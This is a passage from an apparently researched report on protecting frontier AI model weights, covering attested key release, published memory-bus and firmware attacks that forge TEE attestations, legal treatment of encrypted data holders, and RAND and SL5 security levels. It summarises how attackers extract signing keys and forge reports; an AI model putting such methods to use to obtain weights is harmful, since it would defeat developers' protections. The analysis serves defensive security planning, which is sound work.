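The developer can require, for example, that five of seven people approve any new measurement after at least two teams have reproduced the build. No single employee could then obtain the weights by changing which software receives the key, but any five of the seven could still do so by approving a program that writes the weights out.

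## How far can attestation be trusted against someone with physical access?

A list of approved software protects the weights only if the attestations that reach the key-management service (KMS) are genuine. An attestation is a short file, and anyone can write one. It counts as evidence because it has a signature that only a genuine chip should be able to produce.

### What an attestation rests on

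An AMD server processor contains a secret number called the root seed. A small security processor on the same chip combines the seed with the version of its firmware to produce a signing key. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key, and that certificate chains up to AMD's root key. Intel's system adds a step, in which Intel certifies a provisioning key for each machine and that key certifies the one that signs attestations.

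The KMS checks the chain of certificates from the manufacturer's root key down to the report's signature. A valid chain shows that the report was signed with a key that the manufacturer certified. It doesn't prove that no one has copied that key out of the chip.

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, users have to trust AMD not to have built a back door into the silicon, to keep its root keys safe and to issue authentic certificates. They also have to trust that the security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws. If an attacker could make the chip measure one program and run another, the report would be false even though its signature was genuine.

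### What a stolen signing key would unlock

A thief who has extracted a signing key can meet every condition of the strict key-release rule in the previous section. He writes a report containing the approved measurement, which isn't secret, and the nonce that the KMS has sent. He adds his own public key and signs the report with the extracted key. The KMS then encrypts the data key to his public key, and he can decrypt it on a laptop with no trusted execution environment (TEE).

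The signing key needn't come from one of the developer's machines. A rule that accepts any genuine Intel processor also accepts one that the thief bought second-hand. Attestation proves what code is running but not where (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*), so guards at the developer's data centre don't protect against a thief who uses a processor somewhere else.

The thief still needs the encrypted weights and an account that is allowed to send requests to the KMS. The backup engineer already has the encrypted weights. If he can also use such an account, a forged report lets him decrypt them without any change to the key policy or the approved list.

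An attack that only reads a TEE's memory has a narrower effect than stealing a signing key. The attacker needs physical access to a machine that holds the data key or the weights, and gets only what that machine holds. Memory attacks therefore extend access to people who can touch the developer's machines, while a stolen signing key could extend it to anyone who has the ciphertext and can reach the KMS.

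### Tapping the processor's memory

A server's main memory sits in slots on the motherboard, outside the processor. A TEE encrypts data before sending it there, but the server versions from Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, which means the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An earlier Intel design for PCs didn't have this weakness. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up the stronger method to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

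Someone who can watch the traffic between processor and memory can exploit the repetition. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that researchers built a dictionary by recording the ciphertexts of values they knew. When the processor later used those values in signing an attestation, the researchers could recognise the ciphertexts and work out the key.

In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot to watch the traffic. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and then extended it to newer memory as TEE.fail. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, whose interposer redirects memory addresses instead of only watching traffic. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's TEEs and SEV-SNP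 is AMD's.

| Attack | Hardware tested | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon processors, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestations |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Contents of protected memory, and the means to defeat attestation |
| TEE.fail | SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon processors, and SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | On Intel, the provisioning key; on AMD, signing keys from a program inside the TEE |

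All three attacks require someone to open the server. WireTap took up to 45 minutes to extract the key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a three-minute attack. A guard who walks through the hall every half hour could easily miss an attack that short.

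Tapping a server's memory costs surprisingly little. Earlier work had put the price at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Even $170,000 would have been little for a thief to pay for a frontier model, given what one costs to train.

The Intel machine the researchers attacked had an up-to-date security status, so a KMS that rejected outdated machines would have accepted its reports. With the provisioning key, they could certify their own signing keys and produce reports for programs that weren't running in a TEE.

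The researchers extracted keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption program, running inside an AMD TEE. They did not extract AMD's attestation key. The result is still bad news for a developer, because the data key for the weights is another small secret in the same kind of memory. The researchers did not try to steal a data key, but it would be rash to assume that they couldn't.

The weights are harder to read with a dictionary because they are a terabyte of varied numbers, and a dictionary works best on data with few possible values. The data key is therefore the greater worry.

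### Why the manufacturers don't plan a fix

Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its technology's protections. Intel had said the same about the two earlier attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation. After WireTap, Intel advised running the servers in secure physical environments (The Hacker News, 2025).

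A software update wouldn't be enough. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip.

Some Intel processors offer an optional memory integrity check (Intel, 2026). The processor stores a code of about 28 bits with each block of memory and checks it when reading the block back. This would catch someone who altered the data, but it would not stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which only need to observe it. An attacker who put back an old block with its old code would presumably also pass the check, because the code does not depend on when the block was written. The codes also take up space otherwise used for error correction.

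*AMD SEV-SNP* argues that these attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. Chuang and colleagues are more critical, pointing out that many companies adopt TEEs precisely so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the machine.

The primer is right that AMD never promised to stop someone with an interposer, so a developer can't cite AMD's technology as grounds for leaving a data-centre technician out of its count. The developer needs evidence about the building to do that. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) noted, some months before the three attacks, that users have to trust the host's physical location and that attestation gives them no details about it.

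### Forging reports without opening the server

Some attackers don't need physical access. In May 2026, Shen and Qin (2026) reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had extracted the root seed from an AMD EPYC Milan processor, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. Their attacker fully controls the host's software and can change the firmware stored on the motherboard, which an administrator can often do through the server's remote-management controller.

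AMD had designed its signing keys so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't expose the keys for newer versions. The security processor puts the root seed through a one-way hash function repeatedly, and newer firmware receives a value from earlier in the chain. Someone who breaks old firmware gets a later value and can't work backwards to the newer keys. Anyone who has the root seed, which starts the chain, can calculate the key for every version. Shen and Qin could therefore forge a report that the machine was running the latest, fully patched firmware.

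They reported the extraction to AMD, whose expert saw no need for action because the attack starts from a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. That gives a developer little reassurance, because AMD's remedy for the earlier flaw relied on customers checking the firmware version in the attestation, and an attacker with a stolen seed can fake that version.

The result applies directly to the server administrator, whom attested key release was supposed to remove from the count of people with access. If she runs Milan machines that the KMS accepts, she may be able to get the data key remotely. The simplest remedy is to stop releasing keys to Milan processors.

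Host software can also extract secrets through side channels without forging anything. If a hypervisor can read a TEE's encrypted memory, repeated ciphertexts may reveal something about the data. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights in this way. AMD's newest processors hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from an interposer, which TEE.fail used to get around the protection.

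### Does the accelerator hold up better?

Memory on a large AI chip is harder to tap because it is inside the same package as the processor cores, with no slot for an interposer. Gu and colleagues write that opening the package to probe it is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA's GPU threat model excludes such attacks but covers tapping the connection to the GPU and removing the card from the server.

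TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's attestation without attacking the GPU. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine signed report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. A forged processor report hid that the GPU belonged to another machine, so their workload passed NVIDIA's check while running with no TEE protection.

This supports a criticism of current commercial chips that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) had made in March in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The draft standard comes from a non-profit task force working out how to reach RAND's fifth and highest security level, which is meant to withstand the best-funded state operations. It calls for accelerators that protect the weights even when the host is compromised or someone physically attacks the hardware, and it finds that current commercial chips do not meet this requirement.

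The draft gives NVIDIA's Blackwell as one example. The chip relies on a TEE in the CPU for memory isolation and code verification, while the draft calls for the accelerator to control both itself. If the CPU's TEE fails, the GPU has no independent way to reject the attacker's instructions.

Thiergart and colleagues also worry that a compromised host could copy the weights out by running only approved GPU operations in a particular order. They suggest having the accelerator's firmware check the whole sequence, or merging the operations into larger programs verified in advance.

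Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for a different family of AI chips, takes the processor out of the trusted part of the system. The accelerator controls its own memory and checks the sequence of tasks. A developer can't order such chips for next year, because manufacturers have to include these features before they finalise a design, and according to the draft this takes years.

NVIDIA's own products also differ from one another, particularly when a model runs on several GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) compares the modes:

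| Accelerator | How it protects a model | What remains exposed or unverified |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper, one GPU | The processor's TEE and the GPU encrypt what passes between them | Everything depends on the processor's TEE |
| NVIDIA Hopper, several GPUs | One customer gets the whole group of connected GPUs | The links between GPUs are treated as private, without encryption |
| NVIDIA Blackwell B300, several GPUs | Customers can share the group, and the GPUs encrypt the links | The customer can't attest the software that manages the links, or the routes it sets |
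| Ascend-CC | The accelerator controls its own isolation | It is a research design |

Frontier developers also use other accelerators, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Tests of NVIDIA's GPUs don't show how well these other chips protect weights, so a developer needs separate evidence for each kind. If a developer serves the same model on two kinds of chip and only one has an attested TEE, it should still count the administrators of the other machines among the people with access to the weights.

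### Releasing keys only to known machines

A developer can keep the key from a processor in someone's garage by listing the individual chips that may receive it. Each chip has a unique identifier, which the manufacturer's certificates tie to the chip's signing key. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each identifier. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in it with the one the organisation signed. In Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, this added about five milliseconds.

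A thief who forges an attestation report with a key from his own processor now fails, because that processor isn't on the list. He needs a key from a listed machine, so he has to gain physical access to the developer's hardware or compromise it remotely.

Several similar schemes exist. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. AMD can give a cloud company signing keys specific to that company, so that a report shows which company's machine produced it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members may witness a machine in person before adding it, and a majority must vote for each addition. This process is slow but suits organisations that don't trust one another.

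The list of chips creates another group of people to count, those who can sign certificates. Any of them could add a machine at home to the list, tap its memory and collect the data key. When a data centre sells an old server, someone must also revoke its certificate, or the buyer will own a machine that the KMS still accepts.

A list of approved identifiers doesn't help against someone who attacks a listed machine. If the administrator extracts the root seed of a listed Milan server, her forged reports will contain an approved identifier. Sakurai's design likewise assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, and makes the organisation responsible for keeping them away.

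### When can the technicians be left out?

A technician who can open a listed server without supervision should count as having access if the server loads the weights. Even without an administrator's password, she may be able to start the machine with her own operating system.

The developer can reasonably leave her out of a count of people who could get the weights alone if the following conditions hold:

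- The KMS releases the key only to listed chips in a guarded building, and no single person can change the list.
- Nobody opens a server alone. The SL5 draft goes further and wants two cleared people present whenever anyone is in the room.
- Technicians have no administrator accounts on the servers, and an unexpected restart sets off an alarm that someone investigates.
- Staff inspect a machine for added hardware before listing it and after every repair, and they remove it from the list before it leaves the building.
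- The list excludes processors, such as Milan, whose signing keys an attacker can extract with software.

These conditions don't stop two technicians who collude, or a technician who colludes with the colleague assigned to watch her. A developer that reports how many people could obtain the weights by colluding should include these people.

Trust also depends on who owns the building. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral party with no reason to cheat host the TEE, and suggests cloud providers, whose data centres are tightly controlled and often at undisclosed addresses. Such a host may be hard to find for model weights, since some of the largest cloud companies train competing models. A developer that rents servers also relies on the provider to tell it how many people can open them and whether anyone ever does so alone.

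## How do other laws and standards treat someone who holds data but not the key?

Hospitals, shops and defence suppliers have stored encrypted data with outside companies for years, so regulators have had to decide what duties a company has when it holds the ciphertext but not the key. Their answers differ a good deal. Most of these rules predate concern about model weights, but they cover people in much the same position as the backup engineer, who can copy a weight file but can't decrypt it.

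### When sending encrypted data abroad is not an export

The US Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technical information ("technology") to other countries. They can apply even if nothing leaves the country. For example, if a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, BIS treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. In January 2025 BIS extended the regulations to some model weights, in a rule it later said it would withdraw. The provisions on encryption predate that rule and cover controlled technology and software in general.

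Since September 2016, a company has been able to send or store encrypted technology abroad without this counting as an export. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the version current in August 2026, sets four conditions:

- The technology is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption.
- The encryption meets a US federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, and the company manages its keys as NIST advises. Another method will do if it works at least as well.
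- The company doesn't intentionally store the data in any of a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China.

If the encryption meets these conditions, the ability to access the encrypted data doesn't count as an export or a release either, even when a foreign contractor copies the ciphertext.

The last condition shows that BIS doesn't consider ciphertext harmless everywhere. BIS cited only "foreign policy reasons" for the restriction, but a hostile government is also the holder most likely to keep a file until it can decrypt it.

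End-to-end encryption here means that the data stays encrypted from the sender's systems to the recipient's, and that no third party has the means to decrypt it. The sender and the recipient can be the same company, so the exemption covers a firm that stores its own files in a foreign data centre.

BIS had proposed a stricter version in 2015 that allowed no decryption between the sender and the intended recipient. Companies objected that their own servers often decrypt and re-encrypt data on the way. The Federal Register's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) allows this as long as the decryption happens inside the sender's or recipient's own security boundary and each boundary lies within one country. BIS refused to accept encryption just because it was "commercially reasonable". An exporter that departs from the federal standard has to make sure its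 own method is as good, whatever its competitors use.

A developer that encrypts its weights before uploading them to a foreign data centre, and keeps the wrapping key to itself, should be able to meet the exemption's condition about third parties. A developer that uses Amazon's default keys probably doesn't qualify. It is harder to say whether a developer qualifies if its key is in the provider's own key-management service, because the provider may be able to use that key.

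The State Department has a parallel rule for military technical data. JD Supra's *ITAR defense controls catches up* compares the two rules and shows that encryption methods outside the federal standard must be at least as strong as AES with a 128-bit key. The military rule also excludes data that someone intentionally sends to a person in an embargoed country or Russia.

### Handing over the key

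A company could abuse the exemption by sending the encrypted file first and the password later. To prevent this, the regulations also cover "access information", which BIS defines as information, such as decryption keys, network access codes and passwords, that gives access to encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form. A company that would need a licence to send the technology needs a comparable one to send the key if it knows that this will lead to an unlicensed release. In 2016 BIS called handing over a key in this way "tantamount" to releasing the technology.

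The decryption key isn't a controlled item in its own right. BIS first proposed to define the transfer of a key as an export. Companies objected that they store and send keys separately from the data, so controlling every key as an item would cause problems for key management. BIS replied in the Federal Register that it had never intended to control keys that way. As a result, sending the same key may or may not need a licence, depending on what the sender knows will happen next.

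Ignorance is a weaker defence for the person who uses the key. Anyone who uses access information to release technology, even to himself, needs whatever licence an export would have needed, and he is liable even if he didn't know the technology was controlled. BIS gave the example of a hacker who takes technology from a database. It said that the hacker caused the release, and that the company that put the technology there is not responsible for it unless it conspired with him or knew what he was going to do.

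In December 2024 BIS added a rule for software licence keys, which let a customer use a program. The rule classifies these keys the same way as the software, regardless of what the sender knows. A developer that ships encrypted weights to a foreign customer's data centre, then sends a key so the customer can run them, would need legal advice on which of the two rules applies.

Export law deals with transfers that have already taken place, so it is less useful to a developer who is counting the people with access to find out who could leak the weights. BIS wrote in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Suppose the weights are controlled technology, and the backup engineer and the key engineer are both foreign nationals working in the United States. The backup engineer has fetched some ciphertext. The key engineer has a decrypt right he has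 never used on the weights, and he could give himself permission to read the files. Neither has received an export so far.

### Encrypted health records

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to hospitals and insurers and also to their "business associates", the companies that handle patients' records for them. HHS, the US health department, says that a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key is still a business associate, because it keeps the records on a hospital's behalf.

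HHS's reason is that the law protects more than secrecy. Encryption doesn't stop malware from corrupting a record, and it doesn't ensure that a doctor can open the record after a flood at the data centre. Losing a record can harm a patient even if nobody unauthorised has read it. The cloud company must also protect the administrative tools that run its storage, and must not improperly cut the hospital off from its data.

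HHS adjusts these duties to what the cloud company can control. If only the hospital decides who can view the records, the hospital can be responsible for checking users' identities. The company may still have to limit who can use its administrative tools. The two should confirm in writing who does what.

As a business associate, the company normally has to tell the hospital if someone steals the records, but it doesn't have to if their encryption met the standard HHS has set. If the thief also got the key, or the encryption was too weak, the company must report the theft unless another exception applies.

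A cloud company that holds ciphertext but no key therefore has duties under one part of HIPAA and an exemption under another. This makes sense because the rules have different purposes. The business-associate rules make someone responsible for looking after the records, while the breach rule is meant to warn people whose private information may have been exposed. Patients can do little with a warning that someone stole a file the thief can't read.

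A developer whose encrypted weights are stolen can re-encrypt its own copy and destroy the old key, but only if it knows about the theft. It should therefore require its staff and cloud provider to report stolen ciphertext, even though a rule modelled on HIPAA's would not require this.

### Payment cards

The payment-card industry's standards body, the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), publishes a data security standard called PCI DSS. It applies to shops and to the companies that process or store card data for them. Before an assessment, a company works out the standard's scope, which is the people, systems and data it covers. A smaller scope is cheaper to assess, so companies would like encryption to reduce it.

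Encrypting stored card numbers doesn't by itself take them out of the scope of PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard, according to PCI SSC's *How does encrypted cardholder data impact PCI DSS scope?* (2026). The council accepts strong encryption as a way of making the numbers unreadable, but a shop that encrypts its customers' card numbers usually has the means to decrypt them too.

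Under PCI SSC's *How does encrypted cardholder data impact PCI DSS scope for third-party service* (2026), an outside service provider may be able to treat encrypted cardholder data as out of scope for PCI DSS. The provider must receive or store only data that another company has encrypted, be unable to decrypt it, and have no access to the keys or the plaintext.

A cloud company that stores model weights could meet these conditions only if the developer encrypts the weights before uploading them. Even then, storing the wrapping key in the same company's key management service would put the exemption in doubt.

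The exemption is for a separate company. It doesn't settle whether a shop can exempt its own backup clerk, who has no key but works near someone who does. A developer faces the same question about its backup engineer and can't use the rule for outside providers to answer it.

### Encrypted storage abroad under EU law

EU data-protection law restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA). In *Schrems II* (2020), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) required companies to add their own protections where the destination country's law doesn't protect the data well enough, but it didn't specify which protections would be enough. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021) to help companies choose.

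European data protection regulators accepted that a European company can keep encrypted backups with a hosting company abroad, as long as the host doesn't need to read them. Among other conditions, their 2020 draft required that the keys be "retained solely under the control of the data exporter" (the European company), as quoted in the public comment *Feedback to the EDPB regarding Recommendations 01/2020* (2020). The company could also entrust the keys to someone else in the EEA, or in a country whose data protection the EU considers adequate.

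This test depends on who holds the key and where they are. A foreign government can order a hosting company on its territory to hand over the files, but it will get only ciphertext. It could get the plaintext if it could also give the key holder that order.

Seald's *Schrems 2 final recommendations on supplementary measures*, a software vendor's summary, indicates that the final version kept this case. According to Seald, the EDPB suggests treating the foreign host as essentially malicious, because the host's government may try to read or alter the data. The exporter can still rely on the host to return the files when it needs them. HHS takes nearly the opposite view of availability and requires the cloud company not to lose the records. The EDPB was worried about foreign surveillance, while HHS was worried about patient care.

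According to JD Supra's *EDPB adopts measures on post-Schrems II*, the EDPB found no supplementary measure in its 2020 draft that would allow a company to transfer data to a foreign cloud provider that needs it unencrypted to do its work. It also found none for a company that gives a foreign firm in the same corporate group remote access to data for business purposes. Encrypting the data in transit and on disk doesn't help if a government can make the recipient share the decrypted data.

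Applied to weights, this reasoning would allow a developer to store an encrypted copy abroad but would count against running the model there, since a server needs the plaintext. Using a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to hide the decrypted weights from the cloud company, would be a weak answer to the danger the EDPB was considering. A government that can order a cloud company to hand over data can presumably also send someone to open the server, and the chip makers don't promise that a TEE will withstand that.

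US and EU rules can both allow a company to send encrypted data abroad for storage, but for different reasons. Under the US export regulations, sending properly encrypted data is not an export. In the EDPB's view, a company that sends encrypted personal data is still transferring it, and the encryption helps to make the transfer lawful. The company still has its other duties to the people the data describes.

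### EDPS v SRB: one file, two holders

In September 2025 the CJEU considered, in *EDPS v SRB*, whether the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The case arose from the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It passed some of their comments to the accounting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS, that the SRB hadn't told them it would share their comments with Deloitte.

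According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person". It may not be personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. But the Court judged the Single Resolution Board's (SRB's) duty to inform people from the SRB's perspective at the time it collected their comments. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them who would receive their data, even if the recipient, Deloitte, could not identify them.

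The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The ruling concerns a regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that it applies equally to the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, because the two laws define personal data in essentially the same way.

A storage company that holds ciphertext without the key seems to have a stronger case than Deloitte for saying that it holds no personal data, because it can't read any of the content, while Deloitte could read every comment and lacked only the names. Much would depend on how likely the company is to get the key, because EU law takes account of any means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, including help from other people.

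### Which reasoning carries over to weights?

Of these rules, the export rule on keys applies best to model weights. If giving someone a key can amount to giving them the technology, a developer should count people as having access if they have the right to decrypt the weights or can grant it to others, as an administrator who can edit the key policy can. The rule's condition about the sender's knowledge shouldn't apply, however. It is fair to excuse an honest administrator from a penalty if someone tricked him into granting access, but the weights are still exposed.

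The payment-card conditions are a good test for outside companies. If a storage firm receives only ciphertext, can't decrypt it and can't get the keys, a developer can reasonably leave the firm's staff out of its count of people who could use the weights. The EDPB's reasoning adds a useful check for whether anyone could force the key holder to cooperate, since a list of employees won't show that a foreign government has power over one of them.

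HHS's reasoning applies to how a developer supervises the people who store its weights. A storage administrator could delete every copy of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, or replace the current version with an old one, so the developer needs controls on her work. But she can't run the model without the key, and counting her among the people with access would make that count a worse guide to the risk of theft.

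The test of what someone is "reasonably likely" to do gives a different result for weights than for personal data. Few people would spend a million dollars to identify the shareholder who wrote a comment about a Spanish bank, but an intelligence service might readily spend that much to get a frontier model's weights. A developer therefore has to take seriously many routes to the key that a privacy lawyer could dismiss.

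The ruling in *EDPS v SRB* is more helpful on who is accountable for the data. A contractor that stores ciphertext can truthfully say that it can't use the model, but the developer that gave it the file still has to explain who on its own side can use the key.

A developer can't decide what counts as access by borrowing one of these rules without considering its purpose. Disclosure, care of the data and notice of a breach are separate matters, and someone who holds data but not the key can be covered by the rules on one and not another.

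| Regime | Question behind the rule | Does someone with ciphertext but no key count? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Has controlled technology reached a foreign country or person? | No, if the encryption meets the conditions; sending the key may need a licence | Ciphertext reveals nothing until someone uses the key |
| HIPAA, business associates | Who must look after patients' records? | Yes | A company can lose or corrupt records that it can't read |
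| HIPAA, breach notice | Does the hospital need to know about a theft? | A thief with well-encrypted records doesn't trigger a report, unless he also has the key | He can't read the records |
| PCI DSS | Which companies and systems must meet the standard? | An outside company may not, if it can't decrypt the data or get the keys | It can't expose the card numbers |
| EU transfers, storage only | Could a foreign government read the data? | Yes, but the regulators accept the transfer if the keys stay in Europe or a country with adequate protection | A government that seizes the files gets ciphertext |
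| EU transfers, processing in the clear | Could a foreign government read the data? | The provider has the plaintext, so the lack of a key no longer protects the data | A government can order the provider to share it |
| EU definition of personal data | Can this particular holder identify anyone? | Perhaps not, but whoever collected the data still has duties | Holders differ in what they can find out |

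## What do AI security standards and developers say about who holds the keys?

Much of the guidance specific to model weights builds on the five security levels RAND proposed in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them weight security levels to distinguish them from a similar scale for protecting research ideas.

RAND offered the levels as a benchmark for security teams, and a company can't formally pass or fail them. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on what belongs in the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

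### Encryption and keys at RAND's five levels

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Encryption of the weights | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit, in storage and on untrusted networks, as a best effort | No specific rule |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | At least 256-bit in storage | All keys in a key-management system, with authentication needed to decrypt |
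| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | As at level 2 | On devices that the developer doesn't share with other organisations or use for less secure work |
| 4 | Most operations by state-sponsored groups | Only approved code inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts the weights | Generated inside the TEE and stored only there |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The weights stay on an isolated network or inside a special tamper-proof device | No way to recover a lost key |

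At level 1, the developer also logs which account accessed the weights, or the storage unit holding them, and when. These logs would record a backup engineer fetching the encrypted file, even though RAND sets no rule at this level for looking after the key.

RAND's two requirements for keys at level 2 are hard to reconcile. The first is cryptographic protection "beyond just programmatic access control", such as a key generated from a password or an authentication device. An employee without the password or device then couldn't decrypt the weights, whatever the permission settings. The second is that every key be kept in a key-management system. But the policy of a key-management service (KMS) is itself programmatic access control, so an administrator who can edit it doesn't need anyone's password to decrypt the weights.

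This may matter little at level 2, because RAND didn't design that level to stop insiders. Level 2 allows the whole relevant development team access to sensitive assets, including the weights. The encryption is meant to protect against outsiders who get hold of a file.

### No direct read access at level 3

Level 3 is the first that should stop a disloyal employee. RAND bars even authorised users from "direct read access to any copy of the weights". They work with the weights in one of these ways instead:

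- They use software that the security team has checked and considers hard to abuse for extracting the weights. For example, it might accept text and return only the model's reply.
- They run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out.
- They read the weights freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND acknowledges that many existing tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings need full access to the weights, so they don't meet any of these conditions. Making another full copy, for a new data centre for example, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

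RAND suggests that the server with limited output send out less than 1% of the weights' total size each year. At that rate, copying all the weights would take more than 100 years. Compressing them to 4 bits each would cut this to a little over 25 years, and RAND advises developers to account for compression when setting the limit.

Like other limits on outgoing data, this one wouldn't protect the data key. At the 400 kilobytes an hour in RAND's example, an attacker could send out a 32-byte key in about 0.3 seconds. So the developer has to keep the key off that server, or at least out of reach of the code that researchers run on it.

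RAND's rule on dedicated devices gives encryption keys as an example of what the devices should hold. A cloud provider's standard key service would probably break this rule, because it usually runs on hardware that many customers share. RAND also says that at level 3 no third-party service should have access to the weights, but a provider that both runs the key service and stores the encrypted weights could plausibly decrypt them. A developer aiming for level 3 would be safer with key hardware reserved for its own use.

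### Keys that no employee holds

At level 4, RAND calls for confidential computing "when available" and requires the TEE to withstand physical attacks, which the makers of today's commercial TEEs don't promise. The TEE may run only signed code that has been audited in advance. That code may output the model's response but not the weights or the key.

The key must be generated inside the TEE and stored only there. Read literally, this requirement rules out the usual form of attested key release, in which a KMS outside the TEE sends the key to it.

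Meeting the condition literally would require the TEE that runs the model to create its own key. Other machines then couldn't read a file encrypted for that one, unless the TEEs could pass the key directly to one another. A developer with a thousand servers might need a thousand separately encrypted copies, and a secure way to get the weights into each TEE in the first place. RAND doesn't explain how this would work, and a commercial developer would probably find a well-guarded KMS more practical.

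RAND also wants the weights stored only in protected places that are physically separate from the outside world, and suspects that standard cloud services can't provide this. It makes no exception for encrypted copies, whereas the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic lets the encrypted file stay in ordinary cloud storage. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) presents that design as a more detailed continuation of RAND's advice, but a developer has to choose between the two when deciding where to store encrypted weights.

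The choice should depend on the attacker. Ordinary storage is reasonable if the main worry is criminals, who are unlikely to keep a file for twenty years in case the cipher fails. Intelligence services, which level 4 is meant to stop, may well do that.

At level 5, developers can keep the weights on a completely isolated network. RAND would allow at most 50 gigabytes of data to leave the network each month, on encrypted media that can each hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights. So an employee couldn't carry out a full copy of the model on a single piece of media, even if the copy was encrypted.

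The alternative is a device like a hardware security module (HSM), but built to run AI models. An ordinary HSM protects the key, but this device would also hold the weights. It could run the model to answer questions and could fine-tune it, but its hardware would prevent it from outputting the weights. No group of employees could extract the weights by approving a new program, which is possible in a TEE whose approved software can change.

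RAND's last and strictest requirement for keys, at level 5, is that there be no procedure for recovering a lost key or for asking someone senior to restore access. If the key is lost, the data are "lost forever". AWS's support staff can restore access to a key, so a developer that allows no such recovery has fewer people to count as having access.

The drawback is that a hardware failure could destroy the model. Spare devices would reduce the risk, but RAND left open whether and how one device should be able to copy the weights to another.

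RAND knew of no working device of this kind in 2024. It said confidential computing on GPUs was not yet ready for production, though the experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step. TEEs have since become fast enough to serve large models. But *AI Security Priorities*, which drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, still listed confidential computing for weights and other AI components as work to be done in 2026. It ranked this work fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

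### The SL5 draft protects encrypted data too

The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues develops RAND's fifth level into more specific requirements. This first version covers measures that take years to prepare, such as measures involving buildings and chips, because the task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

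The draft puts the machines that use the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that run only approved software. Each accelerator needs a secure element, a protected component that stores keys where the host computer can't read them. The accelerator would receive encrypted data, block the host from the relevant memory before decrypting it, and encrypt the results before restoring the host's access. The server's administrator would never handle the key or the unencrypted weights. Current commercial accelerators don't fully meet these requirements.

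A physical limit on outgoing data would make copying the weights out of an enclave too slow to be useful to a thief, even if nobody noticed the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled on a figure for the limit, which would depend on the model's size. They note that it works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs. The limit wouldn't stop a key from leaving, so the developer also needs the secure element.

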